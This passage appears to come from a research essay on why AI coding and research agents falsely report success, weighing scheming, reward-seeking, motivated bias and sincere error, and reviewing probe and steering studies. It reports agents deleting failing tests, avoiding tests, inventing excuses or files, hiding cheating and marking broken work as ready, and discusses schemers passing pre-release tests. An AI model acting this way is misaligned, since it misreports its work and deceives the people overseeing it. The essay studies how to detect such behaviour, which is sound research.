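Different motivations can earn the same score, so other factors must determine which one training favors. A schemer has to reason about why reward serves its long-term goal, and that extra reasoning may fade if training never uses it. On the other hand, a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming. Narrow drives are fast because the model doesn't have to work out what will be rewarded, but they do badly in new situations. If a model has no suitable drive for a new kind of training task but knows what would score well, training strengthens whatever makes it act on that knowledge.

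This last argument is the best reason to expect a general motive, but it depends on how varied training is. If developers use only a handful of kinds of grader, one drive for each may be enough. Once the model gets full marks on every attempt by following those drives, the pushes fall to zero and nothing further favors a general motive. This bundle of drives is also close to what defenders of the training-process view already believe in, so the behavioral selection model doesn't by itself favor either side.

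Mallen and Shlegeris concede several other limits. Current models don't get as much reward as they could, since many never try tricks that would have been rewarded. The order of events may also matter, because a model caught using a crude trick early on may never discover a subtler version that works. Developers also test models before release and retrain those they don't like, which works against reward-seekers but may favor schemers good enough to pass. Mallen has since said that their account leaves out AIs' own reflection on what they want, which could turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. He also stresses that the distinction matters even when behavior in training is the same, because a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they became available, whereas a model with narrow drives is unlikely to be good at strategies unlike anything it was trained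 on.

### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the idea of a reward-seeker to a wider category. A *fitness-seeker* wants influence over what the AI does after release, or wants something that leads almost directly to that influence, such as reward. The category excludes rote habits, such as hard-coding the answers to faulty tests, and schemers, who want influence only as a means to other goals.

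One member of the family cares about the reward for the current episode. Another cares only about what each single action $t$ will bring in,

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, $R_t$ is the same for every action and the two behave alike. An *influence-seeker* would give up reward to stay in use, so an honest test wouldn't expose it. The essay also describes a model that above all wants things to look good to its developers, so that they never notice anything they would want to fix. That is very close to apparent-success-seeking.

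These differences matter in Greenblatt's case, where Opus 4.5 promptly admitted that it hadn't done the conversion. The admission counts against a strong motive to hide failure, but not much against a motive to score well. If developers separately reward a model for admitting its mistakes, a reward-seeker could write a misleading report and then correct it soon afterwards.

But Greenblatt wasn't grading anything, so a reward-seeker would seem to have no reason to mislead him. Redwood Research suggests that some fitness-seekers would act as if they were in training no matter how much evidence they had against it. A model that stopped seeking reward whenever it thought it was in ordinary use would sometimes do so by mistake during training, and score lower. This pressure may be weak, however, if models are never as confident of being in ordinary use during training as they are after release.

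If a defender of this view revises the proposed motive whenever an observation doesn't fit, the motive ends up as complicated as the list of habits it was supposed to replace. Smolin and Wilder avoided this problem with beliefs by restricting the link between belief and behavior before testing it, and someone who attributes a motive to a model needs to do the same for motives.

### A spell-checker and a thermometer

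An argument that language models have motives is too broad if it works equally well for a thermometer or a spell-checker. Suppose a restaurant owner tries ten fridge thermometers and keeps one that reads two degrees too low because it lets the fridge pass inspection. Suppose also that a company releases whichever version of its spell-checker gets the fewest complaints, and that version misses a lot of errors. Both the thermometer and the spell-checker are in use because they make things look better than they are, but neither wants anything.

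Interpretationists can exclude the thermometer, but only with some care. We can predict low readings by supposing that it wants the fridge to look cold, but we can predict them more precisely by supposing that it reads two degrees low, so the desire adds nothing. Still, as Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge, interpretationism can allow very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and a standard that requires only successful prediction is easy to meet. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *does chatgpt have a mind?*, discuss a stricter version, on which a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, provided that its behavior is complex enough.

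Butlin's account excludes both devices. The thermometer never learned anything, and the spell-checker's verdict on one word doesn't change which word comes next.

Artiga and Paternotte's account counts the thermometer's reading as deceptive, since the owner keeps the thermometer because it misleads the inspector. That seems right, because the inspector has been deceived. But the motive is the owner's, so a report can have the function of misleading people even if the system that produced it doesn't want to mislead anyone.

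Mallen and Shlegeris define motivation so broadly that, as they acknowledge, any behavior can be described as a set of motivations, each aimed at the action the system takes in some situation. One of their examples is a motivation to have a closing bracket follow every opening bracket. They see this breadth as an advantage because rote habits and real goals then fit in one framework. But it also means that a "motivation to write confident summaries" may mean only that the model writes them, and defenders of the training-process view could accept every such motivation without changing their minds.

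### What a narrow habit would fail

A natural reply is that a motive shows itself in ways that a thermometer's error can't. A system with a motive uses different means to the same end, finds another way when something blocks the usual one, and pursues that end on many kinds of task. These signs would distinguish a model that wants to look successful from one whose only fault is a habit of closing with a confident summary.

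| Situation | Habit of confident summaries | Motive to look successful |
|---|---|---|
| The model can choose which tests to run | Chooses with no lean toward tests it will pass | Prefers tests it will pass |
| A form that lists only open problems replaces the summary | Fills it in accurately | Leaves out or plays down the serious ones |
| The reader rejects the summary and asks for proof | Repeats the confident wording | Looks for evidence that will persuade |
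| The reader rewards whoever finds the most faults in their own work | Still sounds confident | Lists many faults, perhaps even invented ones |
| The task is new but ends with a summary | Sounds confident | Sounds confident |

The habit lacks flexibility in the first two rows. The third row is harder to judge because repeating a claim can look like persistence, but the habit doesn't change method when the claim doesn't work. Generality is the weakest of the three signs. Nearly every task a model does ends with a summary, so a narrow habit can show up across programming, research and medical advice without any motive behind it. Overclaims on many kinds of task are therefore poor evidence for a motive unless the means differ too.

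Greenblatt's models were more flexible than the habit. They wrote misleading reports, avoided end-to-end tests, and found ways around his checklists. But they were less persistent, since they gave in quickly when a person pressed them.

### Unfamiliar tasks

The motivation view and the training-process view lead to different predictions about a task unlike any in training. Suppose a model runs a greenhouse for a month, and the owner checks on it only through one webcam. A model that wants to look successful to the owner should put its healthiest plants in front of the webcam, and move them if the owner moves the webcam. No grader rewarded it for arranging plants, so it would have to work out what would look good from its aim and its knowledge of what the owner can see.

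A model with only learned habits might still send the owner a cheerful monthly report, because similar reports scored well. But its mistakes with the plants wouldn't tend to fall outside the webcam's view, and some would probably make the greenhouse look worse than it was.

A reward-seeker would rearrange the plants only if it thought the owner's impression, or something like it, would determine its score. A model that wanted to look successful might still leave the plants where they were because it didn't know where the webcam pointed.

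## The view that it is motivated bias without intention

Greenblatt thinks Anthropic's models judge their own work too kindly without meaning to fool anyone, much as people often do. In his essay for Redwood Research, he writes that he hasn't seen these models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way. He suspects that most of the misreporting comes from "subconscious" drives and heuristics, motivated reasoning, and *confabulation* (inventing an explanation for one's own behavior and believing it). He calls this jumble of drives a "kludge" and doesn't think it amounts to a coherent goal. He admits that he is guessing and "psychologizing".

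### What Greenblatt saw

The invented time limits are one of Greenblatt's main examples. Opus 4.5 also used budgets as a reason to stop early, and he learned to avoid any wording that suggested hurry. When he asked about the time limits, the model replied that it had been looking for an excuse to finish. Greenblatt doubts that Opus 4.5 has much insight into its own workings. He thinks its answer is little better as evidence than another AI's reading of the same transcript, so this apparent confession of intent may also be a confabulation.

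The models' reluctance to run tests that might fail may also have a more innocent cause. They tested whole programs badly even when he explicitly asked them to, and he attributes this partly to poor judgment about how to test by hand. They almost never said they were unsure whether they had done a good job. When they admitted to failing, they blamed something outside their control, and they often declared a result impossible when it was probably just difficult.

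People make similar excuses. *Motivated Thinking*, a psychology review by Molden and Higgins, describes how people tend to credit their talent when they do well on a test of some important ability and blame luck when they do badly.

### How a wish can bias a belief

Philosophers traditionally modeled self-deception on one person deceiving another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* explains that this model helps distinguish self-deception from a simple mistake, because the self-deceiver acquires the false belief on purpose. But the self-deceiver then seems to need to believe both the truth and the falsehood at once, and to carry out a plan to fool themselves without seeing through it.

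In *Self-Deception Unmasked*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (2000) argues that ordinary self-deception involves no such plan. He imagines Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died. She likes looking at photographs of the two of them together and avoids the ones of him playing with her brothers, and she comes to believe, wrongly, that she was his favorite. She chose which photographs to look at for comfort, not to change what she believed. Mele compares this to someone in an unfamiliar kitchen who flips a switch to turn on the light and starts the garbage disposal instead.

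A desire normally explains an action only together with a belief about how to satisfy it. Someone who wants coffee walks to the kitchen because they think the coffee is there. Mele argues that desires can bias beliefs without such a belief. In one survey of a million high school seniors, 25% put themselves in the top 1% for getting along with others. Wanting to be good with people probably contributed to this, but hardly any of them can have thought that believing they were in the top 1% would put them there.

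Mele's *When Are We Self-Deceived?* (2012) lists four ways a wish can distort how someone handles evidence. Greenblatt's observations include a close match for each.

| Effect of the wish | Mele's example | Greenblatt's observation |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining away bad evidence | An author decides that the referees who rejected his paper misunderstood it | A model dismisses a failed test as a timeout when the program is in fact hanging |
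| Reading bad evidence as good | A student thinks a classmate who turns him down is playing hard to get | A model learns that an experiment isn't what the instructions asked for, and keeps it as a "control" |
| Attending only to good evidence | Beth dwells on the photographs that favor her | A model shows off a neat sample of a dataset whose questions give away part of the answer |
| Looking for evidence in friendly places | A campaign worker asks her own colleagues whether their candidate is sexist | A model sets up a reviewer with instructions that lead to a lenient review |

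These similarities are only behavioral. When Greenblatt asked whether the dataset had any issues, the model pointed out the problem immediately. It may have noticed earlier and kept quiet, or it may not have looked until he asked.

Mele also needs a way to distinguish motivated bias from ordinary error, such as adding up a bill wrong. In *Self-Deception and Delusions* (2006), he suggests giving the same evidence to people of similar education and intelligence who have no stake in the answer. If most of those who reach a conclusion reject the belief, that is evidence of motivated bias in the person who holds it.

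Language models allow an unusually close version of this test, because a second copy of a model has the same abilities as the first. Greenblatt found that separate reviewing copies gave a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work when he told them to be critical and not to trust existing write-ups. This suggests the first copy could have judged its work better than it did. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the reviewing copies had different instructions, which might have made the first copy more accurate too. They may also share the first copy's biases, and its write-ups sometimes fooled them.

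### Unequal costs of error

Mele explains how a wish could have these effects by drawing on work by the psychologists James Friedrich, Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman. Their idea is that people testing a hypothesis in everyday life mainly try to avoid costly mistakes. The more someone dreads falsely believing a claim, the more confident they must be before they accept it. Simplifying a little, and ignoring the effort of gathering more evidence, we can write the confidence they need as

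$$q^* = \frac{C_{\text{accept}}}{C_{\text{accept}} + C_{\text{reject}}}$$

where $C_{\text{accept}}$ is the cost to them of wrongly accepting the claim and $C_{\text{reject}}$ is the cost of wrongly rejecting it.

Mele's example is a jealous husband who believes on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair, although he wants it to be false. If most husbands would find wrongly suspecting their wives four times as bad as wrongly trusting them, they would need to be 80% confident before believing in an affair. If the jealous husband would instead find wrongly trusting his wife four times as bad as wrongly suspecting her, perhaps because he is desperate to protect the marriage from a rival, he would need to be only 20% confident. When the evidence makes an affair 40% likely, he will believe in it and the others won't.

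The same fear also makes him look for signs of an affair, notice them more readily, and interpret neutral events as suspicious. Mele argues that being more afraid of one error can make the evidence for one side stand out, even if the man doesn't think that searching this way will protect him from the worse mistake.

But something without fears can still be biased when one kind of mistake is worse than another. Engineers make smoke alarms oversensitive because missing a fire is much worse than a false alarm. If it were 99 times as bad, then by the formula the alarm should sound whenever the chance of fire was above 1%. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in their *error management theory* that evolution has shaped human judgment in a similar way. Where one kind of mistake was worse for our ancestors than another, natural selection favored a bias toward the less harmful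 one. On their account, men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest because a missed chance to reproduce used to be worse for a man than a rejection. A man with this bias needn't want the woman to be interested, or know what shaped his judgment.

Training could set a model's threshold in the same way. In the earlier example with a credit for admitting failure, claiming success earned more reward on average whenever the model was more than about 15% confident that it had succeeded. A model could learn to claim success above that threshold without caring how its work turned out. Its bias would then come from the rewards in training, as the training-process view holds.

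If a present desire sets the threshold, lowering the stakes should weaken the bias, whereas a smoke alarm stays just as sensitive in a building about to be demolished. In an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, which Mele describes, 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, and the difference was much smaller among men. When the article described only modest hazards, the women who consumed a lot were no more skeptical than the others. Their bias seems to have depended on how much they had to lose. That doesn't prove that a present desire set the threshold, because natural selection could also have built a bias that responds to the stakes.

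### Wanted conclusions need reasons

Kunda (1990) argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people come to believe what they want only if they can construct a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and they think they are being objective because they don't realize that another wish would have led them to different facts and rules.

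In one study she reviews, researchers told some extraverts and introverts that extraversion leads to success, and told others that introversion does. Both extraverts and introverts shifted their descriptions of themselves toward the trait they were told leads to success, but the extraverts always described themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. The wish to have that trait changed which memories came to mind, and those memories limited how far people could shift their descriptions.

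If models have a bias like this, it should be strongest where the evidence leaves room for argument. Greenblatt's models did oversell most on vague tasks that were hard to check, and they usually gave a straight answer when he asked whether they had completed the full instructions, which leaves little room for interpretation. However, the training-process view predicts much the same, because graders are also most likely to accept false claims about work that is hard to check. To get past Greenblatt's checklist, the models sometimes falsely stated that they had thoroughly completed the task, which fits Kunda's account badly because no reasonable justification was available for the claim.

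Her review also suggests a test. People who expected to defend their judgments to others were less biased if they learned this before seeing the evidence, but not if they learned it afterwards, just before giving their judgment. A motivated bias in a model should follow the same pattern, so warning the model that its work will be checked should help much more before it starts than after it finishes. If the model instead knows its work is incomplete and hides this, even a late warning should make its report more honest.

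By this standard, the model's quick admissions count against Greenblatt's explanation. People who have persuaded themselves that their work is finished don't usually change their minds at the first question. Greenblatt says that the model may have known "at some level" that it wasn't finishing the task. But the question may have made the model look at the evidence again, like the author in Mele's example, who rereads the referees' comments a few days later and sees that they were right.

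### Training a model to justify itself

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether reinforcement learning can produce motivated reasoning. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to write out its reasoning and then give an answer. Some questions asked it to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and others between a safe option and a risky one. A program gave 1 point if the model recommended the option chosen for reward, and 0 otherwise. Apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, the reasoning did not affect the score. Howe and Carroll trained a separate model for each of the four options, and a fifth to comply with harmful requests. Each model wrote 16 responses per prompt, and training used the best and the worst. All five models reached or nearly reached the maximum reward within ten rounds.

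Howe and Carroll then gave the models new questions along with a list of principles that favored the opposite of what training had rewarded. As training went on, all five models increasingly ignored the principles and twisted them in their reasoning to fit the rewarded answer. One model, told to choose the greatest long-term benefit, took the immediate reward and argued, "I may not even need it in a year." Another decided that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would help fight racism. A small monitoring model correctly rejected some answers when it saw them alone but approved them when it also saw the reasoning.

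The researchers measured the change by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One researcher independently rated 50 examples from one of the tests. The two scores matched exactly on 27 examples and were within a point on 46.

A model that had learned to prefer safety explained away instructions to take risks, and a model that had learned to prefer risk did the same with instructions to be safe. The direction of the bias must therefore have come from the reward, not from Llama's original preferences or the merits of the options. The training also gave the models no practice at explaining away instructions, since the conflicting principles appeared only in the tests.

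The design makes the effect look stronger than it might be in practice. On the choice questions, the model had to give its view of the correct response before going through the principles, which encouraged it to defend that answer. The models complied more often when Howe and Carroll simply told them to follow the principles, though compliance still fell during training in most of the tests. The researchers also ran each experiment only once.

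Howe and Carroll define motivated reasoning as reasoning toward an outcome that the reasoner desires, but their rater looked for signs of it in the text, such as logical jumps and vague statements. Even a model that didn't want anything could show the same signs when arguing for the rewarded answer, because training made that answer more likely and language models generally write arguments that fit their conclusions.

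The experiment also differs from Greenblatt's case because the models were biased toward an option and weren't judging their own work. The persuasion experiment by Wei and colleagues is closer, since it made models more likely to accept their own false claims. Howe and Carroll usefully distinguish reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer from reasoning that represents it accurately but is biased. If Greenblatt is right, a model that says its work is complete may be honestly reporting a biased judgment.

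### What does the motivating

The main objection to this middle view is that a motivated bias needs a motive. Beth wanted to be her father's favorite, and the jealous husband dreaded losing his wife. If a model has nothing like a wish for its work to have succeeded, its bias is an ordinary error that runs in one direction, and the training-process view already explains it. If it does have such a wish, the bias seems to come from the model's own motive.

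The second half of the objection is weaker than it looks. A model with the motive described in the previous section chooses its actions because it expects them to make it look successful. Mele argues that a wish can also affect how someone handles evidence without their expecting this to achieve anything. So a model that wanted to have succeeded could misjudge its work without considering how to impress a reader.

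The first half is harder to answer. Mele discusses a hungry cat that mistakes a noise for the sound of food going into her bowl and runs toward it. Few people would call this self-deception, and Mele is willing to exclude such cases by requiring that the false belief come from reflective reasoning. But the cat's mistake may well be motivated, because she is hungry. As noted in the discussion of Dretske, a language model has no obvious equivalent of hunger, and the software that computes its reward isn't part of the model.

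The motive might not have to be a desire. Mele describes a man, Art, who is angry with Bob over a recent slight and so sees hostility in whatever Bob does next. Mele leaves open whether anger could do this by itself, by drawing Art's attention to hostile interpretations, without any wish that Bob should be behaving badly. Greenblatt says that after a certain point in a long task his models behave as if they are desperate to stop, though their writing doesn't sound desperate. One speculative possibility is that some internal state builds up over a long task and biases a model's judgment as anger biases Art's.

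Greenblatt's "kludge" makes the objection harder to avoid. Everything he saw could come from separate drives to finish before running out of room, avoid failing tests and write positive summaries. Calling each drive a motivation adds little unless the drive also changes what the model concludes from the evidence.

### Motive or information

Psychologists had much the same argument about people. As Kunda recounts, critics in the 1970s argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning had a purely cognitive explanation. Someone who usually does well on tests, for example, has good reason to think a failure was bad luck. Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued in 1982 that experiments of this kind couldn't settle the question, because each side could account for any result. Molden and Higgins call what followed an "uneasy armistice".

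Even the caffeine study is open to this kind of reply. A woman who has drunk a lot of coffee for years without getting ill has some evidence that coffee isn't very dangerous. That evidence counts more against a claim of serious harm than a claim of mild harm, so she might have doubted only the more alarming article even if she had no wish to be safe.

Tetlock and Levi suggested describing the process precisely instead of setting the two explanations against each other. Anderson and Slusher (1986) followed this advice and proposed that people explain a success or failure in two stages. Motivation influences which knowledge they draw on, and that knowledge then determines the explanation they choose. In such a model, an informational explanation can be correct without ruling out a motive.

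Other researchers tried to change people's feelings while keeping their information the same. In an experiment that Molden and Higgins describe, people took an intelligence test, rode an exercise bike hard, and learned whether they had passed or failed one, five or nine minutes after getting off. Those told after one minute were still worked up but knew the exercise was the reason, and those told after nine had calmed down. Both groups showed only a slight tendency to credit themselves for success and blame luck for failure. The tendency was strong in those told after five minutes, who were still worked up but mistook this for a reaction to their result. All three groups had the same information about the test, so differences in what they knew can't easily explain why the tendency varied.

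With a language model, researchers can control the information far more strictly. They can give identical copies the same record of the work, change an internal state in one copy, and compare the copies' conclusions. Suppose they found a state that became stronger when failure would have serious consequences. Suppose also that weakening it made the model stop avoiding tests its work might fail, dismissing failed tests and inventing excuses, on many kinds of task. One state would then be biasing several kinds of judgment toward the same conclusion, which is roughly what a wish does in Mele's account. If researchers instead had to remove each of these behaviors separately, a collection of habits would be the better explanation.

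This would avoid much of Tetlock and Levi's problem, but not all of it. Kunda deliberately left aside how the mind represents motives, so her theory doesn't specify what a motive should look like inside a model. A state that passed this test could also be the motive to look successful that the rival view proposes. To tell which motive it was, researchers would have to check what the model concludes about its work as well as what it reports. If weakening the state made only the reports more honest, the model had probably judged its work correctly from the start. If Greenblatt's explanation is right, weakening the state would also change the model's judgment.

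## Whether the model registers that the work failed

A model's false report of success is a sincere mistake, however much training encouraged it, if nothing inside the model distinguishes finished work from work that only looks finished. A model that does distinguish them could have meant to mislead, but it may not have.

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes a model that ran a script to set up new development machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported that the task was done. Evidence of the failure was *available* to the model because the errors were in text it could read. The model may also have *encoded* the evidence, meaning that its internal states differed from what they would have been if the script had worked. And it may have *used* the evidence, meaning that those states affected what it wrote. A model needs all three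 to hide a failure intentionally or to admit it.

### What was in the context

Agents often have no evidence that their work failed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the last, in real open-source projects. The agents completed 95% of the requests when each was given on its own, but only 51% in chains, mainly because of mistakes they missed. They declared a request done once their own tests passed, and when those tests had missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. When asked whether an implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Agents that judge correctness barely better than chance are probably sincere when they wrongly say that their code works, though their errors can still be biased toward reporting success if they avoid tests that might fail.

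The false claims in OverclaimBench are harder to explain as sincere errors. An agent doesn't need good judgment to know whether it opened a file, since the record of its actions is in its context. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. An agent could easily lose track of one or two files in a long review, so if miscounting were the explanation, false claims should be much more common when only a little is missing. The agents seem not to consult the record when they claim a complete review.

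Delegation may explain some of the misleading reports. An agent that hands files to helpers may see only the helpers' summaries, and Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on such claims without verifying them. When Smyth and colleagues required delegation, incomplete reviews by Claude models became more likely to mislead, which is consistent with the models relying too much on their helpers' summaries. However, OpenAI's GPT models gave misleading reports on nearly all of their incomplete reviews even when they had to do all the work themselves.

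Claude Fable 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, has made false claims about code it wrote. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative write-up of a few days' testing, peralice (2026) reports that the model said its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and that the differences were big enough to change what the solutions did.

Some models also fail to register success. *Done, But Not Sure* found that one vision model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached its goal in 399 attempts at simulated physical tasks but didn't report it in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving around instead. If a model like this falsely reports success, that is only weak evidence that it was hiding a failure.

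### What models admit when asked

Greenblatt's models disclosed problems much more readily when he questioned them. When he noticed that the new machines didn't work and asked the model about it, its answer showed that it had registered the script's failure. In another case, several agents had tried different approaches to raising a score, and he asked a model to merge them and describe the differences. One approach was blatant cheating. A careful reader could have worked this out from the model's summary, but the summary didn't flag it, and Greenblatt wasted time having the model tune the result. When he asked about cheating, the model immediately confirmed it.

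These answers show that the evidence was available and that the model could interpret it. But the model may have done so only after writing its report, when the question made it look again.

Greenblatt raises a stranger possibility, that knowledge of the failure was somewhere in the model but not available to its "persona", the assistant character it presents to users. The model as a whole could then be more misaligned than the persona, which might answer every question honestly while something else in the network shaped the report.

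*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a post about OverclaimBench, also asks whether models know that their responses are misleading. The benchmark can't answer this by comparing reports with later admissions, because the researchers chose not to question the agents afterwards, so that the task wouldn't look like a test.

Admissions are also hard to interpret without a comparison, because a model that agrees with any doubtful user would admit to failures whether or not it could detect them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* covers only reports from real sessions that agents had admitted were unfaithful, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents deny real failures or admit to ones that didn't happen. It does show that admissions meant more work for users, who needed 4.3 more messages on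 average to deal with the problem.

A better experiment would be to ask agents the same question after both finished and unfinished work. Gupta's result suggests that the results would depend on the kind of failure. Agents might reliably distinguish a review that skipped files from one that didn't, but fail to distinguish correct code from code with a subtle bug.

Researchers have also tested whether models lie when asked about cheating. *ALEval* does this with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. The most serious concern in the write-up is that models may lie only when researchers force them to choose between failing and cheating. Results obtained this way may be weak evidence of whether a model would lie in pursuit of its own goals.

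### What the reasoning text shows

Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and they sometimes mention the failure there. Zhang quotes the reasoning from the session in which an agent deleted a failing test and reported that it had converted the tests. Just before that report, the agent wrote that it had removed a failing test but most of the core functionality remained intact. The agent had clearly registered the failure, at least for a moment, but its reasoning contains no plan to hide it.

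*Why do models task game* finds that models commonly only appear to complete tasks. Their reasoning before a misleading report is typically just "Let me summarize what I've done." The study leaves open whether such reports come from an intention to deceive or from a heuristic that happens to deceive people.

The absence of a written plan is weak evidence against intention, because a model computes a great deal that it never writes down, and leaving one fact out of a summary takes little planning. Written reasoning is better evidence about harder deceptions, which a model might not manage without writing out the steps.

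In other cases the model argues that a failure doesn't count as one. *Why do models task game* describes a run in which DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds and mark its changes as ready only if it succeeded. It found a safe version that took 224 milliseconds and a faster one that took 143 but matched only 7.7% of the original output. Earlier in the run it had twice reversed changes that altered the output, but now it argued that the instructions didn't explicitly require a match and that the difference "might be considered a feature, not a bug". It chose the faster version and marked it as ready.

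This looks like the motivated reasoning that Kunda describes, in which a person needs a justification before accepting a conclusion they want. But when the model described its changes, it didn't mention that the chart looked different. If it had really come to see the difference as a feature, it would have had a reason to mention it. Also, only two of the 77 runs went this way, and in both the model had noticed that the automatic checks wouldn't catch the problem.

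AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a milder example, in which a group of AI agents built a tool for checking whether people were eligible for benefits and emailed charities about it. Heifer International turned them down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the reply "shows they read and reviewed our tool", then told the other agents that the charity had declined the tool but also "validated" it. The model had registered the rejection, since it reported it, but it overestimated how much the reply counted in the tool's favor.

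### What the internal states encode

Researchers can look for a record of failure inside a model with a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal states as input. They train it on two kinds of examples, such as honest and false reports, and test whether it can tell new ones apart.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), the study by Wen and colleagues that Zhou cites, describes an early attempt. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model was better at convincing people that its answers were correct but no better at the tasks. The people had only a few minutes to check each answer, and the rate at which they approved wrong ones rose by 24.1% on questions about texts and 18.3% on programming problems. Wen and colleagues then tried probing, which could detect models deliberately trained to mislead, but it didn't work on the model that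 had learned to mislead without anyone intending it.

The second model may have had no intention to mislead, so the probe had nothing to detect, or its intention may have taken a different internal form. Models deliberately trained to misbehave often do so only when they see a particular trigger, and a probe can learn to recognize something specific to that setup. The probe's failure therefore shows only that the two kinds of misleading output didn't share the pattern it had learned.

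Even a good probe misses a lot. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested one for falsification, on records of agents using tools under pressure. It scored 0.979 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But at a threshold that set off false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and at a 1% threshold it caught 18.9%. Suppose that half of all runs contain falsification and that the probe flags 2% of the honest ones. If the probe doesn't flag a run, the chance that the run contains falsification is still

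$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.432}{0.5 \times 0.432 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 31\%$$

The same experiment shows why a positive result doesn't establish intention. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe used the internal states of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records. GLM hadn't written the false statements, so the probe must have been detecting something that a reader can pick up from the record. A "deception" signal in the model that wrote a report could likewise come from recognizing deception in the text, without any intent to deceive.

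A probe for failure can also respond to simpler cues in the input. The probe in *Claim Laundering* scored perfectly on the simulated shopping site, but so did a classifier given only the input text, because failures there left obvious traces. Real phone screens provide better evidence, since the models had to infer the failure from long descriptions. There the text classifier scored 0.59, the models' own decisions 0.63 to 0.69, and the probes 0.77 to 0.80. The models' internal states apparently contained information about the failure that their decisions didn't fully reflect.

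In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write reports, giving three small open models both possible tasks and impossible ones, such as tasks with a missing file. A report counted as unfaithful if it claimed a success that the record didn't support, and as faithful if it correctly reported success or admitted failure. Probes for unfaithful reports used the models' internal states from the first step, the last few steps, and the moment before the report. They scored 0.91 to 0.93, while a DeepSeek model that read the full record scored 0.81 to 0.84.

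A probe that does this well can't be detecting only whether the task was impossible, or only whether the model is about to claim success, but it could be adding the two together. The model might separately encode that the file is missing and that its next output will report success, without connecting them. Part of the signal also seems to come from the task itself, since leaving out the first step, when nothing had gone wrong yet, lowered the scores by 0.02 to 0.05. Xu and colleagues say that intention can't be inferred from the record of a run, so they avoid the word "deception".

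### Whether the report depends on the truth

Even if a model encodes its failures, its reports might have nothing to do with them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word *bullshit* for speech meant to influence an audience without regard for whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses an index to measure how indifferent language models' statements are to the truth before and after training on human feedback, and reports evidence that fits Frankfurt's idea.

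In OverclaimBench, agents claimed complete reviews about equally often however much they had read, which looks a lot like indifference. But a model that wants to look successful could produce the same pattern if it always claimed success and kept careful track of its failures in order to hide them. Comparing beliefs with claims can't distinguish this model from an indifferent one that always claims success, because neither model's claims depend on its beliefs. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out what effect the encoded failure has inside the model.

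*Claim Laundering* did this with *activation patching*. The researchers ran a model on two inputs that differed in one respect, such as whether the phone screen showed that an action had worked. They then copied the internal state at one layer from one run into the other and measured how much of the difference in output this restored. In a model with 32 layers, copying layer 24 restored 60% of the screen's effect but only 25% of the effect of a false claim that the action had worked. Copying layer 30 restored 62% of the claim's effect. The screen's total effect was small, so the false claim mostly determined the decision even though evidence against it had already reached the middle of the network.

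Here the model encodes the failure but hardly uses that information. This doesn't suggest that it aimed to deceive, since it acted as though it believed the false claim. It also suggests how one model's overstatement can lead another into a sincere mistake. The researchers had a language model write the records, showing it the screen before and after actions that had no effect. It reported success in 78 of 200 cases, even though it had been prompted to be critical. After reading those false records, three of the models that decide an agent's next action declared the task complete 77% to 94% of the time, compared with 26% to 48% after accurate ones. Greenblatt has seen something similar in his own work, where models are often wrong about something important because another model's write-up misled them. An agent that rereads its own notes on a long task could mislead itself in the same way.

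### Changing the internal states

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, went further and tried to change what a model reported. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it couldn't complete properly because of a broken tool or a missing file. The model either admitted the problem or covered it up, for example by making up a file. They trained a detector to predict which it would do, using its internal states from before the first step that revealed the answer. The detector scored 0.89, and 0.90 when they left out the last seven of those steps. It scored 0.51, no better than guessing, with only the first step of a run, but 0.80 with the first ten, so the signal developed as the model worked on the task.

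Every task in the experiment had some obstacle, so the detector was predicting how the model would respond, not just detecting that the work had gone wrong. Predicting a response isn't the same as detecting an intention, and Li and colleagues say their labels are based on behavior alone. A model that is drifting toward guessing and one that is planning to fool the user would both be labeled "deceptive" if they made the same false report.

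The next step was *steering*, which means adding something to a model's internal states while it runs. At each layer, Li and colleagues changed the state $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the average state in honest runs minus the average state in deceptive ones, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They did this only in runs that the detector had flagged, and labeled a run invalid if it produced no usable result.

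| Outcome without steering | Became or stayed honest | Became or stayed deceptive | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (216 runs) | 121 | 88 | 7 |
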